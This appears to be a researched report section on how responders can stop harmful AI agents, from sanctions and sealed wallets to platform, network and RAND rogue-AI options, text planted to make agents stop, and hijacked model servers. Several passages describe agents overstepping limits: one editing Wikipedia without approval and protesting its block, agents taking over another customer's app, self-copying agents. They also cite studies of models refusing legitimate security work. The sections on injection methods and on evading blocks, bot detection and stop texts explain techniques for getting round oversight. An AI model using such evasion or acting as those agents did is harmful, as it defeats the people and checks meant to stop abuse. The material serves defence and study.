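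### Coins and contracts that nobody can freeze

Bitcoin and Ethereum's currency, ether, have no issuer, so no company can freeze them at an address. Anyone who wants to stop an agent from using them has to act where the agent exchanges or spends them. OpenRouter, for example, accepts cryptocurrency for access to language models, but it can still refuse a particular customer.

Some smart contracts also have nobody in charge. The best-known legal test concerns Tornado Cash, a group of contracts on Ethereum that mix many users' money so that observers can't easily link deposits to withdrawals. More than a thousand volunteers took part in a procedure that permanently prevented anyone from changing or deleting its core contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and six users sued.

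The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in the users' favour on 26 November 2024, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues describe in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. The sanctions laws let the Treasury block property in which a foreign target has an interest, so the court had to decide whether the unchangeable contracts were property. Judge Willett reasoned in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that something is property only if someone can own it, and that an owner can keep other people out. The court held that the contracts were not property because nobody could keep anyone from using them.

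Treasury regulations list contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever" as property. The court answered that everything on the list is something a person can own, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. The court also pointed out that the sanctions hadn't stopped the North Koreans from using the contracts, which kept running for anyone.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a Texas court then barred it from enforcing them. Prosecutors could still charge individuals. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Another appeals court has upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who personally ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs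 Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

The Van Loon ruling probably protects harmful agents less than it first appears to. It binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and the law firm BCLP, in *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, doubts that the ruling's reasoning covers services that somebody still controls. An agent is under some control because it needs a machine, and the machine's owner can shut it out. People can also own the money in its wallet, even if the agent's creator has disowned it. A stablecoin issuer can freeze coins even inside a contract that has no owner, as Circle did in 2022 with USDC at the sanctioned Tornado Cash addresses.

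Qu and colleagues suggest giving agents a limited legal status, so that a court could fine an agent or seize its funds. The people who deploy or profit from the agent would remain liable too, because they might otherwise use it to avoid responsibility. Legal status would give plaintiffs a defendant to name, but it wouldn't ensure that a court could seize the money. A court can order Circle to freeze an agent's USDC, but an order to seize its bitcoin works only if someone with the key obeys it.

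### Agents whose creators can't take the money

The creator of an agent usually has a copy of its wallet key. They can empty the wallet to stop the agent from spending, and a court can order them to. Some developers have tried to give up this power by creating the key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program inside, so outsiders can check that it matches the published code.

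In October 2024, the AI company Nous Research and a group called Teleport gave an agent an account on the social network X and an Ethereum wallet. A program inside a sealed environment changed the account's password and created the wallet key, so the developers had neither. A timer was set to eventually return the X account to them.

Freysa, which appeared the following month, is better known. It began as a game in which players paid to message an agent instructed never to give away a prize fund. After 481 failed attempts, a player won about $47,000 by convincing the agent that its function for sending money was meant for receiving it. The project has since promoted Freysa as a "sovereign" agent whose keys are sealed away from its developers. The game showed that a language model could control a payment and that a stranger could talk it into making one. It didn't demonstrate independence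 from the developers, who had written the rules and ran the service.

Other projects also sounded more independent than they were. Qu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as an autonomous chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, reviewed its posts and managed its money. Spore.fun advertised agents that would breed and compete. Qu and colleagues point out that most such projects have depended on a single source of income, usually the sale of novelty coins, so a change in one platform's rules could end that income.

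Even a properly sealed key gives an agent only limited independence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) criticises companies that say a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets the agent pay without asking anyone, but an administrator can still shut down the servers it runs on, and the host can cut the power even if the key is sealed. If the creator rents the machine in their own name, they can also stop the agent by ending the rental, even though they can't touch the wallet.

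An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is independent, since the code may let its developers install updates. Someone has to read the code to find out. The sealed program may also call a language model on another company's servers, and that company can refuse to serve it.

Shutting down a sealed agent may make its money unreachable for everybody, including its victims, if the only copy of the key is inside the machine. A stablecoin's issuer may be able to destroy the stranded coins and issue new ones to the victims, but nobody can do this with bitcoin. A host that wants to help victims recover their money might therefore cut the agent's network connection first and keep the machine powered while the police and the creator look for a way to retrieve the funds.

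### When cutting off money doesn't stop the agent

An operator who runs a small open model at home has almost nothing to pay for. A computer with a gaming graphics card might draw 500 watts under load. Running it all month at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical US household price, would cost:

0.5 kW × 720 hours × $0.18 ≈ $65

The operator pays for the agent's electricity through an ordinary bill, and the supplier can't tell whether the power is running an agent or a heater. Freezing the agent's wallet may stop it from buying services, but the model keeps running.

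An agent running on stolen computing power costs its operator even less, because the machine's owner pays for the electricity, as when criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Refusing payments can still discourage an operator who runs an agent for profit, since a scam is pointless if its proceeds are stuck in a frozen wallet, but it doesn't deter someone who runs an agent at home to harass people.

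## Blocking the agent at platforms and on the network

An agent on its operator's own computer may cost almost nothing to run, but it still has to reach its victims through other people's services. A mail provider, social network or website can block it without knowing who runs it or where. This stops the harm on that service but leaves the agent running, so how useful the block is depends on how easily the agent can get around it.

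### Closing the account

A platform can suspend an account within minutes of deciding to. The agent then loses its mailbox or profile, its contacts and the account's reputation. On a code-hosting site, it may also lose a blog hosted under that account. Suspension usually harms nobody else unless the agent was using a stolen account. In that case, instead of suspending the account, the platform should sign out every device and help the owner set a new password.

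In March 2026, Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist, an account run by an AI agent. The account had edited articles about AI safety and forecasting and created several new ones. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account soon confirmed that it was an agent built with Claude. Gizmodo reported that Wikipedia blocked it indefinitely for running bot scripts without approval, and that the agent complained about the block on its own blog on 12 March. The block prevented the agent from editing Wikipedia through that account but did not shut it down.

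The approval rule made the decision easier because editors could act on the missing approval alone, without finding the operator or proving that the articles were harmful. Platforms can also require automated accounts to carry a label, name a responsible person or stay below a set number of posts an hour. They can require human involvement in every contribution, as matplotlib did when it turned away MJ Rathbun. An honest operator can comply with such rules, and moderators can remove an account that breaks them without arguing about its intentions.

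But moderators first have to recognise that an account is automated. TomWikiAssist's prose showed that it was, and the agent then admitted it. A malicious operator would tell the agent to deny it. Wikipedia has since tightened its guideline on AI-written text. It now lets editors use language models to suggest refinements to their own writing if a human reviews them and the model adds no content, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the change, warned that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". Volunteers who check articles by hand can't keep up with many such agents.

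A banned operator can also open a new account cheaply. Many platforms try to prevent this by texting a code to a phone number, but operators can buy throwaway numbers that receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily prices of these numbers for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The average price is eight US cents for a Facebook account, ten for X or Instagram and eleven for LinkedIn, according to bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Numbers cost more in Japan and Australia, which the University of Cambridge attributes to SIM card prices and photo ID rules. An operator can avoid the higher price by using a number from another country, unless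 the platform requires a local one.

Limiting what new accounts can do is more effective. Suppose an operator wants to message 1,000 strangers a day on Instagram, and Instagram lets each new account contact only five strangers in its first week. The operator would need:

7,000 messages a week ÷ 5 per account = 1,400 new accounts

At ten cents each, 1,400 accounts would cost $140, which a profitable scam could cover. But that many new accounts behaving alike are much easier to spot than one. The limit on messaging strangers also inconveniences honest newcomers, though most people don't write to many strangers in their first week.

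### Filtering visitors at the edge of a website

A website can also refuse an agent that has no account by checking each request before it reaches the site's server. Many sites leave this to Cloudflare, a company whose network relays traffic for more than 20% of web domains. These checks may use the reputation of the visitor's IP address and technical details of their browser, or require the visitor to solve a puzzle meant to be hard for software.

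These filters stop some AI agents but not others. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents to test sites with different defences. A combination of free, open-source defences stopped three of the six in every configuration. One that relied on Cloudflare's free tools stopped only ChatGPT Agent every time. OpenClaw, the harness that MJ Rathbun appeared to use, got past every defence, as did Claude for Chrome with one of the two models tested. OpenClaw was using Claude models from 2025, which the best open-weight models have probably since overtaken.

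The agents Crawl4AI and Browser Use have stealth modes meant to make them harder to detect, but both modes made the agents more suspicious to some of the filters. One likely reason is that a disguised browser reports inconsistent details.

An IP address with a good reputation helped more. Fayolle and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free bot filter blocked only traffic from known data centres. Their tests came from a university, so the filter let through even cURL, a simple download program that openly identifies itself. An agent on a home computer has a similar advantage because it uses the household's IP address, which has a good reputation.

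A visitor's behaviour on the page may be more revealing. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. The agents scrolled in jumps and either pasted text or typed it with only a few milliseconds between keys. A classifier trained on such behaviour detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare detected one. The result is encouraging, but the classifier's training data included examples of every agent it had to recognise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that future agents may behave more like people, and an operator who controls an open-source harness could add random pauses to its typing today. The method also can't detect an agent that uses a platform's programming interface, because there is no mouse or keyboard activity to observe.

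Another approach is to let honest bots prove who they are. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, does this with digital signatures:

1. The bot's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
2. The bot signs each request with the secret key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature.

The site can then recognise the bot even if its IP address changes, and can limit or block it by its web address. Cloudflare rejects expired signatures, so an impostor can't keep reusing a captured request.

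A valid signature doesn't show that a bot is harmless or who operates it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, write that the system is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and that nothing stops an agent from dropping one identity and creating another. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature. Most requests are unsigned, including those from people's browsers, so a site that refused them all would block its human visitors.

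The standard could still hinder harmful agents indirectly. If search engines and other useful bots all signed their requests, a site could refuse unsigned visitors that looked automated with less risk of blocking a bot it wanted. Cloudflare is already moving in this direction. According to its *Verified bots*, a bot earns the "Verified" label only if it identifies itself, through a signature or a published list of addresses, and does not abuse its access. A bot that breaks the rules loses the label. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* (July 2026) explained that Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. It also announced that from 15 September Cloudflare would block AI agents on pages with advertisements, for domains new to Cloudflare, unless the owner chose otherwise. These defaults affect only visitors that Cloudflare recognises as bots, so an agent that passes for a person escapes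 them.

Blocking an agent service because of one harmful customer also cuts off everyone else who uses it. Cloudflare is experimenting with having such services state whom they are acting for, though Lee and Becker concede that this may not work for people for whom being identifiable is too risky. A block at one site also doesn't carry over to others. Tang and Saadé recommend ways to trace an agent's identity across systems, but the draft standard deliberately leaves out any way for websites to share assessments of an agent.

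### Domains, addresses and connections

A victim can also complain to the companies that connect the agent, or its website, to the rest of the internet. Blocks by these companies reach further than a single platform's but tend to affect more uninvolved users.

A domain name's registrar, or the registry that runs its ending, such as .com, can suspend the name. People can then no longer reach the website by name, and email to the domain stops arriving. This may take a day or two to take full effect, because computers around the world keep temporary copies of the record. Everybody else who relies on the name loses it too, which matters if the agent has taken over an innocent person's site. Since April 2024, registrars for .com and most other general endings have had a contractual duty to act promptly on well-evidenced reports of phishing, malware and similar abuse. The duty doesn't cover defamation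 or harassment. The server behind the name keeps running, and its operator can buy another name for a few dollars and have the site back within minutes, although old links will no longer work.

Blocking an IP address is quicker, because a website or mail server can do it immediately. Many mail servers use shared blocklists, so a single listing can cut the agent off from many recipients. A block also cuts off everyone who shares the address, which can be hundreds of people on a mobile network, and whoever receives the address next. An agent can return within minutes from another address, and operators can rent residential proxies, which relay traffic through household connections. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, the cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern connected from 35 and 34 different networks, respectively, and a reputation service identified only 1% to 2% of their addresses as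 belonging to hosting companies.

An internet access provider can suspend a customer's whole connection. This cuts an agent on that connection off from all online services, including any hosted model. It also cuts off everyone else in the home, who may lose their telephone or a medical alarm, so a provider will usually warn the customer first. The operator can reconnect the computer in minutes through a mobile phone, since an agent that mostly sends text needs little data. Many providers also use a much narrower block against spam, closing the channel that mail servers use to deliver messages to each other. A home computer then has to send its email through a mail provider, which can close the account.

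Upstream carriers link hosts and access providers to the rest of the internet. They are most useful against bulletproof hosts, which ignore complaints. A carrier can drop traffic to and from one address, or refuse to serve the host, which also cuts off its honest customers. In November 2008, two carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian host whose machines controlled several large spam operations, after the journalist Brian Krebs sent them evidence. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight. Within days, McColo briefly got back online through another carrier, and spam recovered within months as the senders moved elsewhere. Cutting off a host can greatly reduce abuse for a while, but few carriers will do it over a single agent.

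### Agents with no website to take down

Many agents have no website or domain to suspend. A website has to accept connections from strangers, so it needs an address they can find. An agent's harness can instead work like a web browser, opening a connection to a mail provider or social network to send messages and check for replies. The replies come back over the same connection. A home router normally blocks connections from outside, but this doesn't hinder an agent that makes only outgoing ones.

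The domain in such an agent's email address belongs to the mail provider, and no registrar would suspend it because of one user. To stop the messages, somebody has to block the agent at the services it contacts or cut its connection. A registrar or host can take down a fake bank page that the agent links to, but the agent can keep writing to victims and send them a new link.

### A fraudulent sender on a home connection

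Suppose an anonymous operator runs a 27-billion-parameter model and its harness on a gaming computer at home. The agent messages strangers on Instagram, pretends to be a relative in trouble and asks for money. It makes only outgoing connections.

The recipient sees only an account name, so they should report it to Instagram first. The internet provider can't act on a screenshot because it needs the IP address and times of the logins, which the police can later get from Instagram.

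| Block | Effect on the messages | The operator's way back |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram suspends the account | They stop from that account | A new account, for about ten cents |
| Instagram limits new accounts | They slow to a few per account | Many accounts, which Instagram can spot more easily |
| Instagram refuses the home IP address | They stop on Instagram, as do those of everyone else in the home | A new address or a proxy, within minutes |
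| The access provider suspends the connection | They stop on all services | A mobile phone's connection, within minutes |
| A registrar suspends a domain | None, because the agent has no domain | None needed |
| A carrier refuses the access provider | They stop, along with all the provider's other customers' traffic | A mobile phone on another network |

The last measure would be grossly disproportionate. Three of the others stop the messages, at least for a time, but none turns off the computer. The model stays in the graphics card's memory and the harness keeps starting new rounds. When Instagram refuses a message, the harness passes the error to the model, which may try again, open another account or switch to email. Without a connection, the agent may keep writing messages and save them for later. If the access provider restores service after a fixed period even though the customer hasn't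 responded, the agent may then send them.

Blocks work better in combination against an operator who is paying attention. For example, Instagram could suspend the account and refuse new ones from the same computer while the internet provider suspends the connection. The operator would then need a new phone number, a way to make the computer look like a different one, and another internet connection, all at the same time.

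### RAND's options for an AI that has spread worldwide

Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND considered a far more extreme case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He imagined an AI that had spread around the world, could survive without human maintainers and posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. He told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people suggest "wild options" without considering whether they would work. He examined three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly, alone and with global effect: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and software sent to fight the AI.

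The United States would create the pulse by detonating nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would induce high voltages in electronics on the ground. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre wire would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components. But buildings weaken the pulse, and one with metal siding and no windows reduces it to a tenth of its strength. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, and that nobody could know the real effect without trying it.

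The number of weapons is another problem. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take:

150 million km² × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

The nuclear explosions would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Their electromagnetic pulses could wreck power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

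Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and to coordinate its copies. Vermeer looked at three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The largest carriers could stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at the same moment, and many are abroad.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system. If all of them shut down, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies expired. But a capable AI could save the numerical addresses and do without names.
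- **Physical links.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. Some would still get through on private cables, satellites and connections within countries.

Any of these would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of essential industries. They would contain the AI without removing it, and people would have to find the remaining copies without using the internet. Several of Vermeer's objections assume an AI clever enough to find its own way around the damage. Today's agents might well fail if domain names stopped working, but so would most of the services people depend on.

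The third option is to send software against the AI. Programs that Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. They could carry a kill switch for use after the crisis, though the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it first. A "hunter/killer" AI would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But to win, the hunter/killer might need so much independence that people would lose control of it too.

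Vermeer considers such software more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that governments should agree in advance on coordinated local and regional responses. If responders can identify specific targets, he expects that more limited measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, would work better and do less damage.

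## Web content written to make an agent stop

An agent must read a web page or message before acting on it, so the people it deals with can influence it through what they write. A site owner can put text on their own pages that leads the model to refuse its task, give up or waste time. This text is meant to stop the agent, whereas a canary only helps identify the account behind it. The method needs no help from a provider and can work wherever the model runs, even on the operator's own computer. But it is unreliable, especially against open models whose operators expect it.

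### Why an agent may obey a web page

The operator's instructions and the pages an agent reads reach the model in the same text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that current models do not reliably separate instructions they should trust from the rest. Anyone who controls a page can therefore write a sentence that the model may treat as an order. Researchers call this prompt injection, and criminals use it to turn people's agents against them. In one set of tests, planted instructions succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time.

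Defenders began using the same weakness against hacking agents in 2024. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, described a system called Mantis that works in three steps:

1. Mantis runs decoy services beside a server's real ones, such as a login page with a well-known flaw.
2. When an agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis adds an instruction to the reply. Formatting codes hide it from people, but the agent reads the raw text.
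3. The instruction either sends the agent into a "tarpit", a fake file system with endless folders, or gets it to run a command that gives the defender control of the agent's machine.

Telling the agent that it had almost succeeded worked better than telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Mantis was effective in more than 95% of tests, but the tests used GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5, which are all closed models and long outdated.

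*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 defences and includes an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, in its tests. Most of the defences plant false information and give the agent no orders. In one, three files form a loop, each giving the next as the location of a password. GPT-4o noticed the loop but kept rechecking the files, and after three rounds it began inventing hidden ones. The defences protected all 11 practice machines. A few rare character sequences also made Llama produce nonsense. This works even if the model ignores instructions and has no safety training, but each sequence affects only certain models, and the defender usually doesn't know which model the agent uses.

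Newer decoys adapt to the agent. *AgentSnare* (2026) builds more of a fake system as the agent explores it, and *AgentTrap* (2026) answers an attack with a series of false responses that build on each other. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), the defender sends all further requests from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the site, where even a successful break-in does no damage. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare systems that use decoys with equally well-protected systems that don't, so it is hard to tell how much such deception adds to ordinary security.

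### Setting off the model's own safety training

A defender can also show the model a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues put a question about detonating explosives in a server's login message. The agent replied that it couldn't help and stopped its attack.

Tracebit's *Context bombs* describes a commercial version, a short text planted in a decoy password or similar secret. The company, which sells decoys, tested it in 152 attacks by five leading models on a practice cloud account. The text cut the share of attacks that took over the whole account from 36% to 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator rights in 93% of its attacks without the text and in none with it. According to Tracebit, attackers had used the trick earlier, and security researchers found malware in 2025 containing text aimed at the AI tools that inspect it.

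The text needed to stop an agent depends on the model it runs on. In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, Schneier (2026) suggests that mentioning the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests may stop a model from a Chinese developer. He also warns that the method works only on agents with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run local models without them. An open model with its refusals removed may ignore a question about explosives that was planted to make it stop.

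Some strings work only on one company's models. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes a reserved string that makes Claude models end their reply with a refusal every time, whether or not the model judges anything to be dangerous. The string has no special meaning to Kimi or Llama, which have no such rule, and even a Claude user can delete it with one line of code before the text reaches the model. Olejnik's main concern is that someone could hide the string in a document to stop an automated audit of that document.

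### How often open models stopped

In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) report the most extensive test so far. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal details, spreading misinformation or looking for security flaws. They planted text on the second page of each run and counted how often the agent stopped immediately after reading it.

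The table compares three texts. The "command" poses as an order from the agent's own safety system. The "legal notice" says that the law forbids automated visitors to continue. An AI wrote candidates for the "learned text", each designed to convince a model that its task was unauthorised, and a search algorithm picked the one that stopped the most agents in training. The last column shows the results for runs in which the operator had told the agent to ignore such text. The rates exclude runs in which the agent refused before reaching the text.

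| Model | Weights | Command | Legal notice | Learned text | Learned text, agent told to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 96.6% | 73.5% | 82.8% | 18.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | Closed | 89.4% | 27.9% | 74.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 44.9% | 14.1% | 47.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma4-31B | Open | 20.4% | 3.1% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, uncensored | Open, refusals removed | 36.4% | 0.2% | 39.5% | Not tested |

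The three open models are small enough to run on a gaming graphics card when quantized to 4 bits, and all stopped far less often than the closed ones when given the command or the learned text. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because GPT-5.2 abandoned 62% of the tasks even with no text planted, and the exclusion removes only about 25%. Gemma4 abandoned 0.5% of tasks without planted text, so nearly all of its stops came from the text.

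Removing the model's refusals made the legal notice useless, but the command could still work. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing refusals changes how a model responds to its user's requests but not its tendency to obey text that looks like a message from a developer. Schneier's warning therefore applies to texts that rely on safety training, but less to those that rely on this tendency to obey.

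The learned text's 39.5% on the uncensored model overstates how well it works on kinds of task it wasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues trained the text on three of the eight kinds, and on those it stopped the agent about 68% of the time. On the other five, which included cybercrime and harassment, it stopped the agent only 5.6% of the time, while the command did so 25.6% of the time. A defender facing an unfamiliar uncensored agent would probably do better with the command.

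Lee and colleagues also tried a string of gibberish that an algorithm had optimised to make Llama 3.1 8B refuse. It stopped 3.7% of agents on average, and only 14% when they tested it on the same Llama model under the same conditions.

All these rates assume that the agent reads the text. If an uncensored agent has a 36% chance of obeying the command but visits the right page only half the time, the chance of stopping it falls to 18%. A stop also ends just one run. If a timer restarts the agent and the attempts are independent, the chance that the command stops three in a row is:

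0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 4.7%

### Operators who expect the text

An operator's easiest countermeasure is to add a paragraph telling the agent to ignore any text that tells it to stop. When Lee and colleagues added such an instruction, the command's success rate fell from 96.6% to 20.2% with GPT-5.2 and from 20.4% to 0.4% with Gemma4. The learned text held up better on average, but it also stopped far fewer agents than it had without the instruction.

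An operator can also filter pages before they reach the model. In tests by Chocron and colleagues, a filter meant to remove canaries badly damaged the agent's work, likely in part because it was instructed to remove session tokens and request numbers, which websites often need. A long order to stop looks nothing like a session token, so a filter could probably delete it with much less damage. The operator could instead have a separate copy of the model read each page and pass on only the facts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls this kind of isolation effective, but notes that it makes information from different sources harder to combine.

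*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) says developers are also making models and harnesses more resistant. It cites a hacking agent that correctly identified 97% of open-source decoys when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% when they didn't. But recognising a trap may not be enough to avoid it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites research in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised.

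*Say Shibboleth* describes decoys that identify the model an agent runs on without relying on the agent's obedience. The decoys withhold something useful, such as a password, until the agent completes a task, such as describing a software change. From the agent's answers, the system picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. This doesn't stop the agent or identify its operator, but it could help a defender choose text that makes that model stop.

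### Better models may be harder to stop

Developers have to teach models to distrust instructions on web pages, because otherwise a page could get an assistant to send its user's passwords to a stranger. That distrust also applies to a victim's order to stop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* reports that this training reduces the risk of prompt injection but doesn't eliminate it, so defensive text will probably become less effective without failing completely.

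A developer could train a model to accept any request to stop, but strangers could then stop honest agents, as they could with a built-in stop phrase. Lee and colleagues suggest a standard channel through which a website could prove its identity and state rules that agents must follow. Honest operators might well adopt it, but a malicious operator who controls the harness could leave it out.

Text that triggers safety training may hold up better than a command to stop, because it doesn't depend on obedience. It exploits a different flaw: models often react to alarming words without considering the purpose. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found that leading models refused 43.8% of legitimate requests to make a system more secure when the wording resembled an attack. Telling the models that the work was authorised made them refuse more often. Developers have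 good reason to fix this, and a model that judged purpose better might also recognise that a question about explosives in a login message was irrelevant to its task.

### Stopping the wrong agents

Lee and colleagues also tested the texts on GPT-5.2 agents doing 250 harmless tasks. The agents completed about 79% of the tasks with no text planted, but only 22% with the learned text, 1.6% with the legal notice and 0.8% with the command. The command therefore stopped almost every harmless agent, but only a fifth of the malicious GPT-5.2 agents whose operators had prepared them for it. The texts would probably disrupt harmless agents less if those agents used a less obedient model.

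This is a serious drawback for a public website. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) points out that many sites already block all suspected bots because they can't tell helpful agents from harmful ones, and that some agents help disabled people use the web. The planted text could also confuse people. Many agents read a page through its accessibility tree, the description that browsers prepare for screen readers, so a screen reader might read a carelessly hidden command aloud to a blind visitor.

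Lee and colleagues recommend using the text only where an agent could do the most harm, such as on payment pages. A decoy is more selective, because honest visitors have no reason to touch it. The method therefore suits hacking agents much better than agents that harass people or run scams, which often use the same pages and message boxes as everyone else. A company that plants such text should also keep its own security agents away from it.

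### What the law allows

Site owners can generally decide what their own pages say, but they can still break the law by what they publish there. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage someone else's computer without authorisation. Damage includes making data or a program less available. Text that only leads a model to decline a task is unlikely to count, but an instruction to delete the agent's files might.

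The legal notice in Lee and colleagues' test probably overstates the site owner's rights. It says that an automated visitor that continues is accessing the site illegally under American, British and European law. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a US federal appeals court found that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably doesn't prohibit collecting data from public pages. The notice may still stop a model even if a court would reject its legal claim.

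Taking control of the agent's machine, as Mantis can do, is much riskier. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers and has no exception for victims who hack back. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have created a limited exception, but neither passed. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also prohibits unauthorised access. Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis's takeover feature only in isolated environments and acknowledged the legal problems.

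A counterattack could also hit another victim, such as the Modal customer whose application OpenAI's agents took over.

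## Agents on hijacked machines and agents that copy themselves

An operator who doesn't want to pay for a machine, or be known to the company that rents it out, can hijack someone else's. The most useful person to reach is then the machine's owner, who can switch it off at once and usually wants to, but often doesn't know anything is wrong. In 2026, security companies caught several operators running attack agents on other people's models. In laboratory tests, agents have also taken over machines and installed copies of themselves, and responders would have to find another owner each time this happened.

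### Attack agents that use other people's models

The security company Symantec described the most ambitious of these agents in October 2026. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model, and that summer an operator's software sent it the entire prompt meant for a real model. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026), the prompt included instructions to find new targets, break into them, steal passwords and databases, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. The model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval.

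That number is a limit in the instructions, not a count of what the agent did. Poireault (2026) notes in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the decoy never ran the attacker's tools, so the capture shows what the operator wanted but not how well the attack would have worked.

An operator who uses a stranger's model doesn't pay for the computing or risk a ban by a model company. But Symantec found that the agent also looked for gateways, which pass requests on to a company's paid account with a model provider. If the agent uses a gateway, the provider can stop the abuse by revoking the account's key.

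The security company Sysdig had seen a similar tool under development. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, reports that on 12 June somebody connected an automated hacking tool to a misconfigured model server that Sysdig could observe. They used the server for about eight and a half hours while adding and rewriting parts of the tool, and returned two days later. The tool requested seven models by name, including three from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that the server couldn't have offered. The operator had apparently simply replaced the address of a paid service with that of the open server.

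All the targets Sysdig saw were on private networks, and some were practice applications that the operator had set up. Clark accepts that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, but points out that using the server without permission was still illegal.

At least one operator has aimed an agent at a live target. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three operators whom the company's decoys caught between March and May 2026. One sent a 140,000-character prompt, directed the agent at a well-known French auction site and repeatedly told it to try again. Zenity blocked the attempt. The other two had not yet named a live target.

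### How many model servers are open to strangers

Many of these operators look for Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own hardware. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a newly installed copy accepts connections only from the same computer. It doesn't ask for a password, though, so an owner who opens it to the internet lets anyone use its models or add new ones.

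Estimates of how many owners have done this differ more than twentyfold. Clark cites a count of roughly 175,000 open Ollama servers in more than 130 countries, while the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 in a scan on 10 November 2026. The larger figure probably includes every server that researchers saw over several months, many of them only briefly. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) gives a third count, attributed to Mysterium VPN, of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required authentication. Censys (2026), a company that maps the internet, reported that exposed AI infrastructure had increased by 63% in nine months, so the problem is probably growing whichever count is right.

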